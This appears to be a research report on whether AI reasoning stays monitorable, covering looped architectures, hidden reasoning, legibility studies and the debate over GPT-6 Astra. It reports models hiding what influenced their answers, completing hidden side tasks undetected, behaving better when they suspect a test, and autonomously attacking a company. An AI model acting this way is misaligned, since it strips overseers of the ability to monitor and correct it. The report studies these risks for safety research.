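Newer looped models use far fewer passes. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 transformer blocks (groups of operations that make up a layer) twice. It stores the weights of 22 blocks but needs about as much computation as a model with 44, and as much memory for the results of earlier tokens. Its developers tried more passes and found that the small gains didn't justify slower and less stable training. Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, runs 48 blocks four times.

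Raschka also reports a comparison, at equal training computation, between an ordinary transformer and Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design from 2025 that sets the number of passes for each token. The ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size. Among larger models, the looped design caught up and often did better, though several of the results were very close at the largest training budget. Looping therefore seems to help modestly in models that are large enough. Either architecture could also write out its reasoning, so the comparison measures the value of looping rather than the value of giving up text.

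In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Liu (2026) found that looped models running for many iterations sometimes overwrite correct intermediate results, or even undo a finished solution, which Liu calls latent overthinking. A model that reasons in text can also abandon a correct result, but the earlier step stays in the text, where the model can return to it. Liu's remedy is a running summary of past states, with a learned rule for how much of each update to accept.

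With this change, a model of only 7 million parameters solved 97.9% of the puzzles in the Sudoku-Extreme collection and kept improving past 20,000 effective steps. It solved 13.6% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 with two attempts at each. Sudoku suits a loop because the whole problem fits in a fixed grid that the solver can refine repeatedly. Very long unwritten reasoning can therefore work, at least for small specialised models, but these models don't have to draw on broad knowledge or explain anything.

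### What ordinary models can do without writing

Standard models can reason without text because every layer does some computation, and they have become much better at answering hard questions immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks. It used the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes, and such horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast, so the benefit of writing has increased.

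GPT-6 Astra then exceeded the trend. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts Astra's horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes, based only on mathematics.

The exact figure is uncertain because the tests were too easy. Astra got at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a direct fit gave an implausible horizon of 150 minutes. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied gave about 9 minutes. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the horizon was about a minute and a half with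 the imaginary benchmarks included.

The scores on individual tests are easier to interpret.

| Test, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Looking up a chain of linked facts | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

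Astra improved greatly on several tasks that require sequential steps, where a model without written reasoning should struggle most. It improved much less on sudoku and crosswords. The two models received slightly different instructions, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 1% to 55%.

Filler text can help too. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by 12 points. The extra tokens gave the network more positions to compute in, much like the placeholders in the Coconut experiment. On one test about strategic scheming, however, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

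### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Better prediction of text seems to be one source of this ability. Developers measure it by perplexity, which Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the beginning of the sentence, and the researcher records the probability it gave to the word that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average, over all the tokens in a test text, of

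−ln(probability of the correct next token).

Suppose a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The negative natural logarithms of these are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, which average 1.54. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is *e* raised to this average, or about 4.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely words.

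Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's perplexity values in November 2026 and argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures were measured on code that the models had not seen in training, and correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

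Predicting text well can require unwritten reasoning. For example, if a file of code contains a calculation followed by its result, a model that predicts the result well has to do the calculation, or something like it, without writing any working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when they have lower perplexity. Some architecture changes improved this ability further. OpenAI used this ability and a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought as indirect measures of monitorability. OpenAI concluded from these imperfect measures that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

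*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum analysis from December 2026, makes the same argument more forcefully (draganover, 2026). It reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. It also argues that looping, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, can add to the effect, and asks every leading developer to publish the relation for its own models. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, because newer models also tend to be larger, with better data and more training of other kinds. Still, anything that makes a model better at predicting text is likely to let it do more between one word and the next, and developers have strong reasons to keep improving prediction.

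Perplexity is a limited measure of a model's ability. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test data and on how a developer splits text into tokens. They also leave out everything a model learns after its initial training. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2's perplexity was hardly better than GPT-4's, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable and came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training after the initial stage and from written reasoning, and perplexity did not clearly start falling again until GPT-5.3.

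That history suggests a rough way to estimate how much progress a developer would give up by holding perplexity steady to limit unwritten reasoning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated that when the perplexity of their base models is held fixed, open reasoning models' scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. On this estimate, a developer who stopped improving perplexity would progress about half as fast. The figure comes from open models, and Ivanov is unsure that it applies to the leading companies. The policy might also fail, since a change of architecture could still increase unwritten reasoning at the same perplexity.

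### What a more monitorable model costs

OpenAI had already tested a less drastic option in December 2025, replacing a large model with a smaller one that writes for longer. A larger network does more computation per token, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing.

OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest of which used about 100 times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. The larger models had more layers and wider ones. OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and recorded its average score on three capability tests: GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and programming problems from Codeforces.

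To measure monitorability, OpenAI used 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In some, the experimenters changed something, such as adding a hint, and a monitor had to work out from the chain of thought whether it had affected the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the method the model had used or predict whether it had cheated. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, and as *monitoring monitorability* (2025) explains, its score was

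(share of true cases it detected) × (share of other cases it correctly cleared).

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags every model as cheating scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

OpenAI then compared models at equal capability, since a small model might otherwise look easy to monitor only because it does less. Values between the tested effort levels were estimated by linear interpolation. At equal capability, small models at high effort were generally easier to monitor than large ones at low effort, but using them incurred the monitorability tax.

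Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token takes eight units of computation from the large model and one unit from the small one. The large model scores 70% after writing 1,000 tokens, which takes 8,000 units. The small model needs 16,000 tokens, and therefore 16,000 units, to reach the same score. With 16,000 units, the large model could have written 2,000 tokens and scored 73%. The monitorability tax is then either twice the computation for the same score or a score 3 points lower for the same computation. OpenAI's actual trade-off was of this kind, and OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small compared with the gain in monitorability.

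A small model can replace a large one running at low effort, but presumably not the largest model at its highest effort, which customers with the hardest problems want. In the invented example, the small model also has to write 16 times as many tokens, one after another, so the user may wait longer even though each token is quicker.

Some of the evidence is also weak. Each model had only one training run, so one unusual run could distort the pattern, and OpenAI's medium-sized model clearly didn't fit with the rest. The capability tests resembled the models' training tasks. If larger models handle unfamiliar tasks better, switching to a smaller one would reduce capability more than these tests suggest.

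Asking for more reasoning only when somebody needs it takes less compute. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, and also gave the monitor the new chain of thought. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had reasoned little the first time, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply, because the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did.

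## How readable the reasoning of released models is, and whether stronger models are harder to follow

If models reason better when their reasoning doesn't have to be readable, the strongest released models should also be the hardest to follow. Researchers can check this without training any models, by scoring the readability of released models whose reasoning is visible. The results are hard to interpret, though, because these models differ in many ways besides readability.

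### Unreadable text from DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) had an AI judge score the readability of reasoning from 14 models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero (an earlier version trained without example solutions) and Alibaba's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters, then gave the final response in coherent prose. The reasoning of Claude models was noticeably easier to read. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to be less readable, and reasoning became less readable as questions got harder.

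Jose also tested whether the unreadable text helped. When he cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%. If that is a relative fall, a model that had answered 60 of 100 questions correctly would now answer about 28. The unreadable text seemed to help, so a developer who banned it might lose much of that accuracy. Jose considered several explanations for the text, including hidden messages, leftover words that no longer serve a purpose, and accidents of training.

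A simpler explanation for R1's unreadable passages emerged in 2026: a badly configured host may have produced them. R1's weights are public, so many companies host the model, and Jose had used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to these hosts. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist had noticed that a badly configured host can make R1 produce "token soup", a jumble that looks almost like words picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The unreadable passages in Jose's paper looked similar.

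For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a host called Novita, whereas Jose had sent all his requests to one called Targon. Both runs used the first 100 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, without the multiple-choice options. R1 attempted each question three times, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less readable text.

| Measure | Targon (original run) | Novita (new run) |
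|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Attempts scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Attempts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No attempt in the new run scored above 5. Jose had suggested that the hosts with readable output were running compressed copies of R1, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored the weights in the same 8-bit format. This question matters less because Novita's copy was both easier to read and more accurate, so it was probably the less damaged of the two. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist could not compare either host with an official version.

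Of the 60 original attempts unreadable enough to score 7 or more, 42 also gave incorrect answers. On questions where the three original attempts averaged at least 7, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the hosts, because the original run had gone worst on these questions and a second run on Targon might also have done better. The difference over all 100 questions doesn't have this problem.

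Jose replied that the new run was "pretty convincing" and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. He said he should have tested how well each host's copy performed instead of relying on OpenRouter's labels. He still finds some of the other results interesting, especially those suggesting that models get some use out of illegible reasoning. He also thinks the results for Alibaba's Qwen models depend less on the host, though he isn't confident.

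### Better than no text, or better than readable text

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "helps". Unreadable text may help compared with writing nothing more, or compared with writing readable text instead. Only the second comparison bears on whether requiring readable reasoning lowers performance. The table gives two invented cases.

| What the model has written before it answers | Accuracy in case A | Accuracy in case B |
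|---|---|---|
| A readable opening, then nothing | 30% | 30% |
| The same opening, then unreadable text | 55% | 55% |
| The same opening, then readable text | 65% | 50% |

In both cases, cutting off the unreadable text lowers accuracy by 25 points, so an experiment like Jose's would give the same result. But a readability requirement would raise accuracy by 10 points in case A and lower it by 5 in case B, so we can't tell from the 53% fall which case applies. Cutting off the text also leaves the model with less reasoning, which would lower accuracy on hard questions even if every word had been clear.

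In response to the new run, Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning could help a model even if legible reasoning would have helped it more. He thinks this would still be a concern, because the model would get more out of the text than a human monitor could. nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction and had meant only that the illegible text was no better than readable reasoning. nostalgebraist also suspects that Targon's gibberish was no better than stopping early, but did not test this.

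One test in Jose's paper comes closer to the second comparison. He generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and checked whether the more legible attempts at each question were more often correct. He found very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions the more legible attempts did better or worse. This suggests that selecting readable attempts would lower accuracy only slightly on average. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model's text may become less readable when the model is struggling. In that case, unreadable text could help and still appear mostly in attempts that were likely to fail.

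The judge is another source of error. One of the three attempts from Novita that scored 5 lost marks for repetition and for chemical notation that might confuse a reader who didn't know it, though perhaps not a chemist. Jose had also heard from others that his judge gave some legible text a worse score because the reasoning was hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes similar limits of AI judges, as well as difficulty reproducing in open models the illegible reasoning researchers have seen in OpenAI's models.

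### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

Researchers can measure readability without a judge's opinion by testing what a reader can do with the text. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning traces by running 12 open models on 7,033 problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic. The weaker models were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 1 billion.

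They split each trace into sentences and gave the weaker model the problem with the first few sentences, then with progressively more. Each time, the weaker model could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering. If *a*(*x*) is its accuracy after reading the first *x*% of a trace, the main score, called first-order transfer utility, is

*U* = average of *a*(*x*) over *x* = 2, 4, …, 100.

Suppose the weaker model's accuracy is measured at four points, after it has seen 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the trace. If its accuracy at these points is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the score is 50%. If the trace skips steps the weaker model needs and the accuracies are 10%, 10%, 10% and 90%, the score is 30%, even though the weaker model gets more answers right after seeing the full trace. For a fair comparison, Roytburg and colleagues scored only problems that all 12 stronger models had solved.

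The models that solved more problems tended to write less useful reasoning, but the relationship was weak. Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.39, on a scale where −1 means one ranking exactly reverses the other and 0 means no relationship. Adjusting for the length of the reasoning changed it only slightly, to −0.37.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for usefulness |
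|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 6 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 9 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 10 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 12 | 7 |

Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and DeepSeek-R1 are clearly exceptions to the pattern. They came third and fourth for accuracy but first and third for the usefulness of their reasoning. Magistral-Small is an exception in the other direction, with middling accuracy and the least useful reasoning.

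With so few models, a few exceptions can change the result. The correlation between the table's two columns of ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. Without Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, it would be about −0.56. Without the two GPT-OSS models instead, it would be about +0.27, so the more accurate models would look slightly more useful to weaker ones. The published figure has a narrow margin of error, from −0.42 to −0.36, but that precision must come from the large number of traces, and it doesn't show that the next 12 models would follow the same pattern.

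Models from the same family make a better comparison, because they share more of their training. The table has three such pairs, from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. In each pair, the more accurate model ranks one or two places lower for usefulness. This fits Jose's observation about larger models, except that the more accurate Qwen3 model is the smaller one. The differences are small, and three pairs would all differ in the same direction by chance one time in four.

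The usefulness measure captures something a supervisor would care about. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether the stronger models' mathematical solutions were right. They scored these judgments from 0 to 1, where a high score requires catching most wrong solutions with few false alarms. On problems that most of the stronger models had got wrong, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.85 when judging DeepSeek-R1 and 0.80 when judging Kimi-K2-Thinking, but only 0.47 when judging GPT-OSS-120B. On the science questions, usefulness no longer helped to predict how well the weak models judged solutions after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that the weak models lacked the knowledge to check the facts.

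A trace that is useful to a weaker model may still be hard for a person to read. OpenReasoning-32B came second for usefulness, but its traces averaged 5,716 tokens, about eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B's. Longer traces were generally more useful to the weaker models, but they would take a person longer to read. Roytburg and colleagues did not test the traces on people.

### Near-perfect scores on hard questions

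Emmons and colleagues found almost no unreadable reasoning in five leading models of 2025. They collected correct responses to hard questions from four benchmarks, including AIME, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each chain of thought for legibility and coverage.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
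| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No chain of thought scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. The judge found no strange encodings and deducted points mainly for repetitive or convoluted arguments and for R1's occasional switches into Chinese. The faults in coverage were more serious. Qwen3 sometimes guessed at a crucial step and hid the guess, and GPT-OSS sometimes gave a solution that did not appear in its reasoning.

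R1's score of 99.2% is hard to reconcile with Jose's original results but consistent with the new run. Emmons and colleagues also left out wrong answers, which may have raised the score. They did this because hard questions can confuse a model and lower the quality of its reasoning, and they wanted to know whether successful reasoning was readable. In Jose's data, the same rule would have removed at least 42 of the 60 least readable attempts. A supervisor has to read the failures too, so the scores probably overstate how readable these models are in everyday use.

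The scores also depend on how much the judge can infer. A strong judge may not flag a missing step that would stop a weaker reader, and Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's ability implicitly determines which steps a model can skip. When the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge, Qwen3's legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6% and R1's from 99.2% to 97.8%, while the Gemini models' scores hardly changed. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B did so well here and so badly with Roytburg and colleagues' much weaker readers.

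These scores give no evidence that stronger models are harder to follow. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more capable of the two Gemini models, had about the same legibility as Flash and better coverage, whichever of the two was the judge. But legibility scores were so close to the maximum that the test was unlikely to detect a small difference.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that their reasoning was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier Claude models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing. On rare occasions, passages were almost completely illegible. The two are versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, and that model was the most capable Anthropic had trained as of June 2026.

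The comparison comes from an automated audit in which another AI model put each Claude model through about 2,900 sessions of simulated situations. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen qualities, including "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as reasoning that is unlike a human's and hard to follow. Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this quality than the three earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

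Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In a few kinds of task, the model's reasoning filled up with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis when it ran long. The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model's reasoning on this puzzle started out understandable but gradually became incomprehensible in most of the long attempts. In one excerpt, card symbols, arrows and capitalised words are joined by hyphens and interrupted by skulls, a German curse and a long scream.

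Unlike R1's jumbled tokens, the excerpt still seems to track where the cards are and which moves must come first, so it may be a working shorthand. If so, requiring full sentences would make the reasoning much longer, and the model might reach its length limit. Measuring the cost would require knowing whether the model solves the puzzle less often when its reasoning stays readable, which Anthropic doesn't report.

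On other tests, Mythos 5's reasoning held up about as well as that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic used mathematics and physics questions that have only a few known routes to the answer, and checked how often a model that answered correctly had written down one of those routes. The decline in readability therefore seems to depend on the task and on how long the model has been reasoning, which a single score for each model would hide.

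There is one hint that Anthropic accepted some loss of readability to improve the model in other ways. The company asked Claude Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal discussions, and Claude listed reasoning legibility among the things that had got worse. Claude added that staff had expected some of the declines as likely results of decisions made to improve other aspects of the model, but it did not specify which, so this may not apply to legibility. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

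The next model improved on most capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But these tests measure what a model can hide when instructed to, and a model could score highly on them even if its ordinary reasoning is easy to read.

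This kind of control also does not always increase with capability. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier models, Mythos 5 followed instructions about the content of its reasoning 64% of the time, compared with 78% for the less capable Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8.

### Why comparing models cannot establish a cost

Even a strong correlation between capability and unreadable reasoning would not show that readability reduces performance. Measuring a leading model's legibility tax requires a version of the same model trained only for correctness, and nobody has released such a pair. Comparing GPT-OSS-120B with Kimi-K2-Thinking can't isolate the effect of readability because the models also differ in data, size, architecture and training methods.

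Some of those differences affect readability directly. Roytburg and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS-120B's condensed reasoning to training for efficiency, and DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed Mythos 5's chain of thought to training rewards in a small fraction of episodes. A model's readability depends partly on such decisions and errors, which may have little to do with how well it solves problems.

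Greater capability could also make a model's reasoning less readable. An experienced mathematician skips steps that a student has to write down, but could include them if asked. If stronger models leave out steps because they can do them internally, requiring those steps would use more tokens but might not lower accuracy. A correlation across models would look the same whether stronger models could write out the skipped steps or need their private shorthand.

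Training only for correctness did make solutions unreadable in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, but released models have been through many other kinds of training.

Observing released models is more useful for ruling out strong claims. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models in its group, and its reasoning was also the most useful to weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, solved hard problems with reasoning that another model rated almost perfectly clear. High performance at that level therefore did not require unreadable reasoning. Either model might still have performed better if its developer had cared less about readability, but reading its output cannot show whether it would have.

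### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Outside researchers can't read the full reasoning of most leading commercial models. Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash from their study because the developers provide only summaries of the reasoning. A readable summary is weak evidence that the original was readable, because a second model can turn a page of shorthand into a clear paragraph. A summary can also omit steps, which would make the reasoning look less complete than it was.

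This skews the evidence towards open models and those whose developers publish the full text. OpenAI, which can read its own models' reasoning, found in 2025 that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. It compared them with only three models from other companies, all of which expose their full chains of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Emmons and colleagues could include Gemini because they work at Google DeepMind.

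Outsiders depend on what each developer chooses to measure and publish about the strongest models, and the results are hard to compare. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores in its audit depend on the mix of situations tested and are useful mainly for comparing models within the same audit. The AI Security Institute did get full access to Mythos 5's reasoning before release, but it compared the model only with two other Claude models.

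## What developers have chosen when performance and readability conflicted

If competition favours opaque systems, developers are likely to give up readable reasoning once it lowers performance enough. Their choices so far are evidence about that prediction, although they seldom publish what they gained or lost. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the closest thing to a test, but the central claim about its design comes from one anonymous source.

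### The report about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, or looped layers. It cited an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Hashim gives a commercial reason for the design: it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, adds that many businesses were complaining about the price of the most advanced models. Hidden reasoning is also harder for rivals to use in distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output.

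The size of the saving is unclear, and none of the figures here comes from Astra. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes comparisons at equal training computation, in which looped models had at most a modest lead. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum analysis from the day after the report, cites a lower estimate, that running a block of layers twice is worth 1.38 times as many parameters. At that rate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion, and the saving would be mainly in memory.

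Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He worried mainly that a company with a looped model could keep increasing the hidden computation until the model hardly needed text. Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident in July in which several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and he said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was also alarmed and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

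Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting worse, for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", welcomed the reply as great news, while Greenblatt wanted to know more.

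### What OpenAI has confirmed

| Claim about Astra | Where it comes from | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | Anonymous source | Neither denied nor categorically confirmed |
| The technique improved its performance | Anonymous source | No published comparison with and without it |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | Confirmed |
| Its chain of thought is much harder to monitor | OpenAI's own tests | Confirmed |
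| The architecture caused that decline | Critics' hypothesis | Rejected |

OpenAI's statements about the first claim are hard to reconcile. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which implies that it uses some. But Tomek Korbak, who works on monitorability at OpenAI, wrote that no leading company had yet trained a recurrent model at full scale, and that the day one did would be one of the darkest in AI so far. He may reserve "recurrent" for models that pass a hidden state from one token to the next. In November, Davies and Bearman wrote that OpenAI had still not categorically confirmed the looped design.

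Pachocki's figure is compatible with looping, since a 32-layer network run twice is about as deep as a 64-layer network run once. The figure also suggests that Astra still has to write out long computations. But GPT-4's weights aren't public, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

A factor of two could also matter a good deal. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the number of layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long, since 1.3^2.6 is about 2 and 2^2.6 is about 6. The estimate is shaky, and repeating old layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The comparison with GPT-4 also doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

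Greenblatt pointed out that the number of passes might be low for now but easy to increase. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a different problem: in some looped designs, the early passes on a new token can read stored results from the late passes on previous tokens, so text is no longer the only way for those results to reach the early layers. Hidden reasoning could then continue from one token to the next while the text served as filler, and limiting the depth per token would not limit the total depth. OpenAI has not said whether Astra works this way.

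### What the system card adds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter chains of thought that left out evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, much of the gap between Astra and Sol disappeared. In two test environments, however, Astra was still harder to monitor, sometimes because it gave independent-sounding reasons that hid what had influenced it. Shorter reasoning also costs less to run, so making a model more efficient can reduce monitorability even without looping.

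Astra also had far more control over what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, while solving a problem. Astra obeyed in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that none of the 13 models studied scored above 15.4%.

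OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not specifically responsible for Astra's increased control over its reasoning. It found that the increase accompanies a greater ability to work without written reasoning. That doesn't fully rule out architecture as a cause, because OpenAI's own research on base models found that some architectural changes improve this ability. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that the decline is too large for general progress to explain. Reinforcement learning made models in the earlier study worse at controlling their reasoning, but it made Astra better. Mowshowitz suspects some other change in training or architecture. Settling the question would require a version of Astra trained without looping, which only OpenAI could build.

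OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. But 9.6% of Astra's runs included reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% of Sol's, so Astra's good behaviour may be partly a response to being tested. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. It says it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it does not state the limit.

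OpenAI therefore accepted reasoning that was harder to monitor to release a more capable model. If the reports are right, it also chose not to use a technique that could have improved performance further. The case supports the prediction that developers will give up some readability for performance, but not that they will do so whenever it improves performance.

### Promises to protect the chain of thought

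*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) asked developers in July 2025 to study how to keep reasoning monitorable. Its roughly forty signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo signed. The paper cited Geiping and colleagues' looped model, whose design The Information described as similar to Astra's. The researchers signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

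*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes OpenAI's rule of rewarding the results of reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. Under this rule, a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention from its chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users partly to protect this rule, since a company that shows customers the reasoning will want to make it presentable. Preventing distillation was a secondary motive.

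OpenAI's rule against supervising its models' reasoning does more to keep that reasoning candid than to keep it clear. Kirchner and colleagues' baseline model also earned reward only for right answers, and its text became unintelligible. The rule may also reduce performance somewhat, because OpenAI can't reward good reasoning steps in training. Pachocki says the rule is getting harder to apply because models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages.

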